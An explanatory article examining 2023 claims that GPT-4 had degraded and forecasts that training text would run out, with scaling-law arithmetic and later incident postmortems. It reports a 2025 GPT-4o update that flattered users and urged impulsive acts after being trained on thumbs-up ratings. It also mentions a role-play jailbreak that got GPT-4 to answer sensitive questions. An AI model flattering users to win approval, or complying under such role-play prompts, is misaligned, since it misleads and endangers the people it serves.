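# Claims that AI progress is stalling: the GPT-4 regressions reported in 2023 and the forecasts that training text would run out by about 2026

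## What were the two claims, and what must one know to judge them?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. In 2023, people shared two pieces of research as signs that the models had stopped improving or would soon stop.

The first claim was that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had got worse since its release in March 2023. It spread that July, after many regular users had believed it for a couple of months from their own experience. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June versions the same tasks, and their results seemed to confirm the decline.

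The other claim was a forecast about training text. In *Will we run out of data?* (October 2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that AI developers would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026 if current trends continued. They worked at Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research institute that collects data on AI trends. The forecast reached a much wider audience over the next two years through articles such as The Conversation's *Researchers warn we could run out of data to train AI*, which included the condition about current trends in its text but omitted it from its headline.

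Neither claim supports the other, though both sound like evidence of a stall. A company can make a released model worse with a careless update while training a better successor, and it can reverse the update within days. A shortage of text would affect only future models, because a finished model no longer needs its training text. What it learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Showing that progress itself had stalled would require comparing each new generation of models with the last, which neither piece of research set out to do.

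### How a chatbot is made and changed

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that one English token is about 0.8 words, while OpenAI's is three-quarters of a word, or about four characters. The ratio varies with the language and the kind of text, so any conversion is rough.

Pre-training is the long first stage of training. The model predicts the next token throughout a huge collection of text, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the right tokens more likely. For the largest models this takes months and costs so much that developers do not repeat it for a model they have already released. The resulting base model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

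Fine-tuning comes next, and it is far cheaper. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the base model learns from examples of ideal responses written by humans or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Changing the signals or their weights changes how the chatbot behaves, and a company can do this many times with the same base model. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT without changing its name.

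The last step is deployment. People use the model through a chat window, and software developers use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send prompts and receive answers. The same name can refer to different models over time. In June 2023, OpenAI announced in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) that the name "gpt-4" would switch from the March version to a new one on June 27. Developers who wanted a particular version could request a snapshot, a dated and fixed copy of the model, by using the name "gpt-4-0314" for March or "gpt-4-0613" for June. OpenAI promised not to change a snapshot in ways that would affect its output.

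Some model names refer to different versions over time by design. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 2026 lists one called "chat-latest", which points to a model that ChatGPT currently uses and that OpenAI updates regularly. A company can also change a chatbot without any training by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. OpenAI also retires old snapshots. According to its *Deprecations* page, the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 went offline on March 26, 2026, and the June 2023 snapshot was scheduled to follow on October 23.

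We therefore need to distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor did in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* in July 2023. A capability is something a model can do under some suitable prompt. Behaviour is what the model actually does with the prompt it gets. For example, a manager might tell a shop assistant who speaks fluent French to answer everyone in English. A customer who chatted with the assistant in French in March and hears only English in June may well conclude that the assistant has forgotten French, when the instruction has changed the assistant's behaviour and not the capability.

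Narayanan and Kapoor argue that pre-training supplies a model's capabilities, while fine-tuning can bring them out or suppress them. If so, a model's capabilities should stay fairly constant after release while its behaviour varies a good deal. This probably oversimplifies a little, since reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers may also make a model better at finding them. But it is a reasonable starting point for comparing two versions of one model released three months apart.

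The definition also makes a loss of capability hard to demonstrate. A good answer shows that the model has the capability, unless it was a lucky guess, but a bad answer may show only that this prompt no longer works. To establish a real loss, a tester has to try other prompts and get bad answers from those too. It is safer to call a changed answer behaviour drift, meaning that the service responds differently to the same prompts over time, whether or not its capability has changed. For someone whose software depends on one carefully worded prompt, drift can do as much damage as a real loss, as *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* acknowledges.

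### Why forecasters count text

Judging the forecast about training data requires different background knowledge. Forecasters often reason about AI progress through its inputs. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) lists three: algorithms, computing power ("compute") and data. Much of the progress up to 2023 came from using more compute and data. According to the paper, GPT-4 took about ten thousand times as much compute to train as GPT-2, a barely coherent model from 2019. For most of that period, the main obstacle to a bigger model was getting enough chips. If chips are the only constraint, the trend can continue for as long as companies can make and pay for them, but a forecast based only on chips will be too optimistic if text runs short first.

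Simple arithmetic ties the two inputs together. Researchers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. For a model with $N$ parameters that reads $D$ tokens in training, the total compute $C$ is about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

The approximation goes back to Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations to make the prediction and about four more to work out the correction during training. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains the factor of 6 in the same way.

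The equation leaves developers a choice, because the same budget can pay for a large model that reads little or a small model that reads a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split by training over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their measure was the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. They estimated the best split in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked out the lowest loss at each level of compute. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. And they fitted a formula to all the results:

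$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from training on too little text. If $D$ stops growing, a bigger model shrinks only the second term, and the loss can never fall below $E + B/D^{\beta}$, however much compute goes into training.

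All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues then tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same training compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task, and scored 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

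Chinchilla read 20 tokens for each of its parameters, and this became the rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, the split of a budget that gives the best model: $D \approx 20N$. Putting $N = D/20$ into the compute equation gives $C \approx 6D^2/20$, and therefore

$$D \approx \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}$$

Villalobos and colleagues used this formula in the 2024 revision of their forecast to turn projected compute into projected demand for text.

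For a budget of $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about twice Chinchilla's, $20C/6$ is $4 \times 10^{24}$. Its square root gives 2 trillion training tokens, or about 1.6 trillion English words. The best model for that budget has 100 billion parameters. With 100 times the compute, the best model has 1 trillion parameters and needs 20 trillion tokens, ten times as much text. This is very close to the 21.2 trillion tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues projected from their own fits for a model with 1 trillion parameters.

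The figure of 20 is fairly uncertain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a calibration from real training runs, since it does not follow cleanly from the fitted formula. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original result, cites evidence that the best ratio is lower when the text is of higher quality. But the text needed for a given compute budget varies only with the square root of the ratio. If the right ratio were 10 or 40, the amount of text would change by a factor of only about 1.4, and a hundredfold rise in compute would still require ten times the text.

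The assumption of equal growth matters more. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that most extra compute should go into larger models, with only 1.8 times the tokens for each tenfold increase in compute. By that rule, a hundredfold increase needs only slightly more than three times the text, and any shortage would come much later. The Chinchilla result made the supply of data a pressing question for forecasters.

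### What "running out" means

The data stock is the estimated amount of existing text that developers could use for training. In these forecasts, exhaustion is the point at which a single training run would use as much text as the stock contains. Training does not use the text up, so the same company and others can train later models on it. The forecast date is when the size of the largest training datasets, which has grown fast, would catch up with the size of the stock, which grows slowly. After that date, developers could no longer enlarge their datasets simply by collecting more of the same kind of text. Villalobos and colleagues say explicitly that progress need not halt then.

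Two common practices shift the date. One is overtraining, which means training a model on more tokens than is compute-optimal. Developers usually do this deliberately, because the same training compute then produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run, though somewhat weaker. Overtraining by a factor of five means using 100 tokens per parameter instead of the Chinchilla rule's 20. With the budget of $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, that gives a model of about 45 billion parameters trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens. The demand for text rises by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, so text runs out sooner if developers overtrain their largest models.

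The other practice is to use the same text more than once. A pass is one run through the training data. (The technical term is "epoch", which has nothing to do with the institute.) The $D$ in the compute equation counts every token the model reads, including repeats, whereas the stock counts each text once. A model that reads 20 trillion tokens in two passes needs a collection of only 10 trillion. If a model learned as much from the second pass as from the first, two passes would double the useful size of any stock, and the text would run out later. The Chinchilla experiments cannot show how much a model learns from a second pass, because every run stopped before the end of its first.

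## Did the 2023 tests show that GPT-4 had become less able?

Chen and colleagues sent identical prompts to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. They kept the default system prompt and set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to 0.1. This left so little randomness that chance could account for only small differences between March and June, so a large difference had to come from OpenAI's update.

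The first version of the study came out on July 18, 2023, according to the changelog of *LLM Drifts*, the public repository that holds its data. It covered four tasks, each with one main measure:

- The models had to think step by step and decide whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The measure was the share of right answers.
- They had to write programs for 50 problems from the "easy" category of LeetCode, a website where programmers practise. The measure was the share of responses that the site's automatic judge accepted exactly as the model had written them. The researchers called these "directly executable".
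- They received 100 sensitive questions, such as a request for ways to make money by breaking the law. The researchers read every response and counted the direct answers.
- They had to solve 467 visual puzzles from a collection called ARC, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The measure was the share of grids that came out exactly right.

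Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy on the primes fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The share of GPT-4's programs that the judge accepted fell from 52% to 10%, and the share of sensitive questions GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5%. Its score on the visual puzzles rose by about 2 points.

Only two of these results, the primes and the programs, look like a decline. OpenAI presumably wanted GPT-4 to refuse more requests for help with crime, and the puzzle score improved. The primes made headlines. In Fortune, Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem...*, wrote that GPT-4 had recognised 17,077 as prime in 97.6% of attempts in March and 2.4% in June. The percentages were actually shares of 500 different numbers, and 17,077 was one of them. Zou was more cautious in the same article, saying the main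 message was that such drifts happen and that people need to keep monitoring the models.

### A test in which the answer was always yes

All 500 numbers were prime. The list came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which studied how a model justifies a wrong answer. Primes suited that study because when GPT-4 wrongly calls a prime composite, meaning that it has smaller factors, it usually gives factors that anyone can check. For example, it wrote that 9,677 was 13 × 745, which is 9,685. But the list is a poor test of whether a model can recognise primes, because a model that answers "prime" every time gets full marks.

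Narayanan and Kapoor raised this objection within weeks, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, and some arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose a model cannot tell primes from composites at all, and says "prime" to a fraction $q$ of the numbers it sees, whatever they are. It gets a fraction $q$ of the primes right and a fraction $1-q$ of the composites. On a balanced set, with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

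$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for any value of $q$. A model with $q = 0.976$ gets 488 of 500 primes right and 12 of 500 composites, which makes 500 out of 1,000. A model with $q = 0.024$ gets 12 primes and 488 composites, which also makes 500. On the primes alone, the first scores 97.6% and the second 2.4%, though neither has any idea which numbers are prime.

The two critics tested the same four snapshots on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", while GPT-3.5 showed the reverse pattern. They concluded that all four models were equally bad at the task and differed only in their default answers.

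They avoided composite numbers that are easy to recognise, as most are. For example, 16,450 ends in 0, so a model can label it correctly from the last digit alone. They used only numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 that are the product of two primes, and discarded any with a factor below 30. The number 2,491, which is 47 × 53, passes this filter. Its digits don't show that it is composite, so a model has to try the divisions to tell it from a prime.

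The March version of GPT-4 appeared to be trying possible divisors. When the researchers asked about 19,997, it calculated that the square root is about 141.4 and listed the 33 primes from 3 to 139. This is the right list to check, because 19,997 is odd and every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The model then wrote that none of these primes divides 19,997 and correctly concluded that the number is prime, but its response contains no division.

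The omission matters because a model can do only a limited amount of calculation between one token and the next. Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, helps because every token becomes part of the input for the next one. If the model writes down a remainder, it can use that remainder later. Zhang and colleagues point to theoretical work implying that models of this type cannot test sufficiently large numbers for primality in a single step, assuming some standard conjectures in computer science. A list of candidate factors with no quotients or remainders gives the model almost nothing to base its conclusion on. The model could write the same list and conclusion for a composite number of about the same size.

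Narayanan and Kapoor would accept a response that prints the remainder for every candidate factor as clear evidence of reasoning. They are unsure about one that goes through the candidates one by one and only asserts that each is not a factor.

In their revised paper, Chen and colleagues examined eight randomly chosen March responses. They judged the logic mostly sound, and the conclusion was right in seven cases. Some of these responses show actual calculations. For 2,647, the model wrote out a quotient for most of the candidate divisors and got one slightly wrong.

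The eighth response, on 4,323, gives more support to the critics. The model tried 17 candidate divisors and wrote each time that the division left a remainder. But 3 and 11 divide 4,323 exactly, and the model gave the correct quotients, 1,441 and 393. The researchers describe the error for 3 as a calculation mistake, although the model had calculated the quotient correctly and still added "with a remainder". It seems to have been completing a pattern and not checking anything.

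### Why most of the programs failed

The code result has a simpler explanation, which is a change in formatting. Each prompt contained a problem, a template to fill in and an instruction to generate only the code. The March version of GPT-4 followed this instruction. The June version wrote similar programs but put three backticks and the word "python" before them and three more backticks after them. These marks come from Markdown, a simple formatting language, and chat windows use them to display code in a separate box. They are not valid Python, so LeetCode's judge rejected the whole response.

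Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the newer model had been marked down for trying to be helpful. They also wrote that the study had not evaluated whether the code was correct. That seems a little unfair, because under the revised paper's definition the judge accepted a program only if it also passed the site's tests. But the measure combined format and correctness in one number, so a fall in that number did not show which of the two had changed.

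For the revised paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and submitted the programs again. The March version of GPT-4 stayed at 52%, because there had been nothing to remove, and the June version went from 10% to 70%. GPT-3.5 scored 46% for March and 48% for June. GPT-4's apparent decline was now an improvement. I would not read much into a difference of nine easy problems out of 50 (35 solved in June against 26 in March), but the result gives no support to the idea that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

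The formatting failure was still real, because the prompt had asked for code only and the June version added extra marks. A company whose software passed GPT-4's output straight to a Python interpreter would have seen most of its requests fail after the update, though a programmer could have fixed this by having the software delete the marks.

### The balanced test and the puzzle of the 84%

Chen and colleagues released an expanded version at the start of August 2023. *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts over Time* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a shorter paper on the maths and code tasks, went to a workshop that year. The full study appeared in the Harvard Data Science Review, as *Journal Article* (Price, 2024) recorded in March 2024. It covers eight tasks, and its prime test includes 500 composites as well as the original 500 primes.

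| Task in the revised study | Questions | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct | 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, correct | 500 | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions, answered | 100 | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Opinion survey, answered | 1,506 | 97.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
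| Questions needing several facts, exact match | 7,405 | 1.2% | 37.8% | 22.8% | 14.0% |
| Programs, accepted as written | 50 | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| US medical licensing exam, correct | 340 | 86.6% | 82.1% | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles, exact match | 467 | 24.6% | 27.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |

The June version scored 51.1% on the prime test, as the critics would have expected. It called nearly every number composite, so it got 99.8% of the composites right but only 2.4% of the primes. The March version's 84% is harder to reconcile with their view, because a model that guessed should score about 50% on a balanced set, however strongly it favours one answer. The March version again got 97.6% of the primes right, but it also got 70.4% of the composites right.

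The choice of composite numbers is probably the explanation. Chen and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from the about 16,900 composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Of these, 67% are divisible by 2 or 5, which is clear from the last digit. The critics used only composites with no prime factor below 30, a condition that only about 5% of the composites in Chen and colleagues' range meet.

A model could label a number "composite" if its last digit is even or a 5, and "prime" otherwise. It would get all 500 primes and about 337 of the 500 composites right, for a score of 83.7%. GPT-4 scored 84.0%. The same rule would label all of the critics' composites "prime", which is very nearly what they observed. So both teams could have measured the March version correctly and still formed very different impressions of it.

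The close match does not prove that GPT-4 followed this rule, and GPT-4 made a few more errors on primes and caught a few more composites than the rule would. But other evidence also suggests that it did. In its response on 16,450, the model stopped as soon as it had noted that the number ends in 0. It also cannot have reliably checked much beyond the last digit. About 82% of the composites in the range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so a model that caught all of these would have scored around 82% on composites, but GPT-4 scored 70%. It also failed on 4,323, which is a multiple of 3.

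"Guessing" therefore fairly describes how the March version handled hard numbers, but it is too harsh for the test as a whole. The instruction to think step by step raised its score on the balanced set from 59.6% to 84.0%. Writing out the steps helped it apply at least an elementary check. The June version gained almost nothing from the same instruction, scoring 51.0% without it and 51.1% with it.

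### The missing working

The June version mostly ignored the request to think step by step. Its responses on the prime test averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]", down from 638.3 for the March version. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same thing when they repeated the test.

This may also explain why GPT-4's default answer changed from "yes" to "no". Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 in the spring, before the name "gpt-4" switched to the June version. It got 374 of the 500 primes wrong when they asked directly whether a number was prime, but only 37 wrong when they added "Let's think step by step". The earlier model therefore already tended to say "no" when it answered at once and "yes" when it wrote out some steps first. If the update merely made GPT-4 skip the steps, many of its answers would change from "yes" to "no" even if what it had learned about primes stayed the same. A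 possible but less simple explanation, which Kapoor suggested to Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, is that OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on fewer primes and more composites after March.

Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could often identify errors in its own answers. In a separate conversation, they asked it whether the factors it had given divided the number. For 346 of its 374 wrong answers on primes, it correctly answered that they did not. Its wrong first answer had led it to produce a false justification that it could reject when shown it separately. This illustrates why a wrong answer to one prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

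The happy-number test shows more clearly what GPT-4 lost by skipping the steps. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits produces 1. For example, 13 is happy because $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$ and $1^2 + 0^2 = 1$. The models had to count the happy numbers in short ranges. The correct answer was 0 for about a third of the ranges and 1 for another third, so a model that always gave the same answer could score only about 33%.

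The March version scored 83.6%, which it could not have done by guessing. For the range from 3,904 to 3,912, it worked through the numbers and correctly found two happy numbers, 3,907 and 3,910. The June version answered "1" and showed no working. It answered "1" for about three-quarters of the ranges, and its score of 35.2% is barely better than it would have earned by always giving the same answer. The critics had reached their conclusion before this test was published, and their claim that the models only pretended to calculate does not apply to it.

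This is the most striking decline in the study. Yet when Chen and colleagues left out the instruction to think step by step, the June version did slightly better than the March version, scoring 32.0% against 27.0%. Nearly all of the difference came from how the two versions responded to that instruction. The study compared only these two prompts. To show that the June version could no longer count happy numbers, researchers would have had to get it to write out the steps, perhaps by asking for the sum of squares at each stage, and then find that it still failed.

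### Did GPT-4 follow instructions less well?

Chen and colleagues proposed that a weaker response to instructions lay behind many of the changes, and they built a separate test for it. They used instructions that required little knowledge or skill, so that a failure would be easier to interpret. GPT-4's compliance fell on all four kinds:

- When told to answer yes or no in square brackets, it complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June.
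- When told not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", it went from 74% to 19%.
- When told to describe something using only words that start or end with a given letter, it went from 55% to 10%.
- When told to put brackets around the first letter of every word, it went from 13% to 7.5%.

The fall of 99 points in the first result makes the change in the model look much larger than it was. The June version did put its answers in square brackets, but it wrote "Yes" with a capital letter where the prompt had "yes" in lower case, and the scoring counted this as a failure. Few people would say that it had ignored the instruction. The result still matters to software developers, because a program that looks for an exact match would break.

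The other results are harder to dismiss. In one example, the researchers asked for a description of machine learning using only words that end in "n". The March version listed such words, while the June version wrote ordinary sentences. The researchers tested this kind of instruction with only 20 prompts, but the drop in performance was large.

GPT-4 also became worse at following some instructions in combination. Between March and June, compliance with three simple formatting instructions given separately (adding a comma to each word, removing quotation marks and capitalising every letter) changed by no more than 4 points. Compliance fell by 24 points when a prompt combined the commas with the removal of quotation marks, and by 9.2 points when a prompt combined the commas with the capitals. In one case with the commas and capitals, the June version put a comma after every letter. Since it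 could still follow each instruction separately, this looks like a real weakness in handling them together, at least with these wordings.

But GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% in the test with questions that need several facts. In this test, GPT-4 searched Wikipedia for the answers while working inside LangChain, a popular framework for building software on language models. The March version had often failed to use the format that LangChain expected. In one case it correctly found that two politicians were both Democrats, but the software returned an error message because it could not read the response. The higher score does not show that GPT-4 suddenly learned to answer hard questions, just as the backticks in the code test do not show that it forgot how to program.

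The survey results also reflect GPT-4's willingness to answer more than its ability. It answered 97.6% of the opinion questions in March and about 22% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions. On the sensitive questions, its refusals became much shorter and explained less. It also became harder to trick into answering them. When the researchers used a well-known prompt to make it play an amoral chatbot, they got direct answers to 78% of the sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. A user who wanted an opinion or a reason for a refusal would have found the June version less useful, but OpenAI may have seen much of this as progress.

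### What is left of the claim

The medical exam comes closest to evidence of lost ability, because the questions have definite answers and neither refusals nor formatting seem to explain the result. GPT-4's score fell from 86.6% to 82.1%, a net loss of about 15 questions out of 340. But the June version again tended to write much less, and in the published example it skipped the reasoning the researchers had asked for. The lower score may reflect a small loss of medical knowledge or a few mistakes from answering too quickly, and the test cannot separate the two.

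Users' votes provide some independent evidence. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) asks people to compare models' responses and converts their votes into chess-style ratings. In December 2023 it rated the March version of GPT-4 at 1201 and the June version at 1152, which implies that the March version should win about 57% of direct comparisons. LMSYS warned that its users might have changed over the summer, and that the March version had not faced the models added after July. It then brought the March version back, and after 1,000 new votes its results were holding up. People probably did prefer the March version, but they may have done so because it gave longer answers or was more willing to answer, and the ratings do not measure how much either mattered.

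By October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) had argued in a talk that there was no evidence GPT-4 had lost capability, and that users needed slightly different prompts to bring that capability out. The first claim holds up well, even against the expanded study. The second is well supported for programming, where removing a few marks was enough, but it remains a plausible guess for the happy numbers because neither team published a prompt that restored the March score.

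The tests showed that OpenAI's update changed GPT-4's behaviour a great deal in three months, and that the June version responded less well to some instructions, including the request to reason before answering. For people who relied on those instructions, GPT-4 had become worse in practice. But the study did not show a general loss of capability, and Zou, who co-wrote it, told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

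## Do chatbots get worse after release, and how can users tell?

Users began complaining about GPT-4 weeks before Chen and colleagues published their tests. On June 3, 2023, one wrote on OpenAI's developer forum that it was like driving a Ferrari for a month and then finding it had turned into an old pickup, as Futurism's *Touching Grass* reported. On June 14, another described a steady decline over the past several days. VentureBeat found similar posts on Reddit from the previous few months. Users guessed that OpenAI had changed the training data, the learning algorithm or the infrastructure.

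The most damaging theory was that OpenAI had deliberately lowered GPT-4's quality to save on computing costs. According to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, this claim spread along with an alleged leak of the model's design. Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, denied on July 13 that the company had made GPT-4 "dumber" and wrote that each new version was smarter than the last. He hypothesized that people who use a chatbot more heavily start to notice faults they had missed.

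Neither side had much evidence. OpenAI had an obvious motive to cut costs, and outsiders would have struggled to detect a cheaper model under the same name, but that does not show that the company switched to one. Zaharia, who worked on the March and June tests, confirmed that the team was not suggesting it had.

The rival explanation is plausible, because a user who tries harder tasks every month will see more failures even from an unchanged model. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, also thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off. But nobody had tested this. Fading novelty should also have made GPT-4 look worse both in ChatGPT and through the API, whereas many of the complaints described in The Decoder's *OpenAI* (2023) were about a difference between the ChatGPT version, which OpenAI adjusted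 regularly, and the API version.

Welinder's denial was also too broad. A week later, OpenAI acknowledged that some tasks might get worse even though most of its metrics had improved, as Scientific American reported. Tests of the March and June API snapshots showed that behaviour had changed a lot, but they did not show what the earliest complainers had seen. The name "gpt-4" did not switch to the June snapshot until June 27, so someone who complained on June 3 was using either the older API model or a version in ChatGPT that no outsider had recorded. The complaints probably had several causes, and it is too late to separate them.

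### How a service changes while its name stays the same

Several kinds of change can reach users without a new model name:

- The developer fine-tunes the model again. Training aimed at one behaviour often shifts others, because developers usually can't match a single parameter to a single trait. Zou compared fine-tuning to gene editing, in which a change made for one purpose can have effects elsewhere.
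- Someone edits the system prompt. In 2025, users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions on three occasions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.
- The service sends some messages to a different model. Vaughan (2026), in *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem*, wrote that some ChatGPT subscribers got 160 GPT-5.5 messages every three hours, after which a smaller "mini" model answered. OpenAI described the switch in its help centre, but by Vaughan's account the chat window gave no sign of it.
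- The provider compresses the model's weights, which is another word for parameters. In this technique, called quantization, engineers store each weight with fewer bits, perhaps 8 or 4 instead of 16. The model becomes cheaper to run, but its calculations change slightly.
- Engineers introduce a fault into the software that runs the model. The program may then choose the wrong token even though the model's parameters are intact.
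- The developer changes a setting or the program around the model, such as how long the model reasons before it answers or how much of the earlier conversation it receives.

Only fine-tuning and compression alter the parameters, so users can get much worse answers from a model that nobody has changed.

### Cases that developers confirmed

In December 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy", for example by outlining a program and telling the user to fill in the rest. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints on X, adding that it had not updated the model since November 11 and had not intended the behaviour. On January 25, 2024, it released a new preview version meant to finish such tasks more thoroughly. OpenAI did not give a cause or the share of users affected in either announcement.

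OpenAI gave a much fuller account of a failed GPT-4o update in April 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. The company edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It did not publish the share of users affected, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

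The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results before launch, but a trial that measures whether people like the answers is a poor way to detect flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

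Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of faults that retraining did not cause. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026. Claude Code is the company's programming tool. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are its small, medium and large models.

| What went wrong | Main dates | What it affected |
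|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 4, 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour; about 30% of Claude Code users at least once |
| A wrong setting corrupted the output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4; no share published |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of tokens | August 25 to September 12, 2025 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; no share published |
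| Claude Code reasoned less by default | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Users who kept the default, as most did |
| Claude Code discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour; no share published |
| The system prompt limited the length of answers | April 16 to April 20, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code; no share published |

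The routing fault of 2025 sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs. It misrouted few requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers greatly increased the number. The second fault sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a user who asked a question in English might get Thai characters in the answer.

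The third fault, a bug in a compiler (the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip), was the hardest to find. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

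Users reported worse answers from Claude in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

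The 2026 episode began in much the same way, with complaints that Anthropic could not reproduce. The bug of March 26 came from an attempt to make resuming an idle session cheaper. The software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, but it cleared it again at every later turn. Claude kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The length limits of April 16 had passed several weeks of testing. When Anthropic later removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

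Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. The lower reasoning setting complicates that claim, because the company knowingly gave up a little quality for shorter waits and lower usage. GPT-4's users suspected something similar in 2023, but Anthropic announced its change inside the product, and users could reverse it with a command. Willison, who had doubted the 2023 complaints, wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) that the Claude Code complaints were "grounded in real problems", although the models themselves were not the cause.

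Widespread complaints can have several small causes. In autumn 2025, a growing number of users reported that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) described a full-time investigation by a team of engineers, which found several small problems and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. A bug that could make the model switch languages in the middle of an answer had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also became less accurate when it summarised a long conversation to make room for more, and a growing share of sessions relied on this feature. Welinder's hypothesis was partly right in this case, since people had begun to use the tool in a way that exposed an existing weakness.

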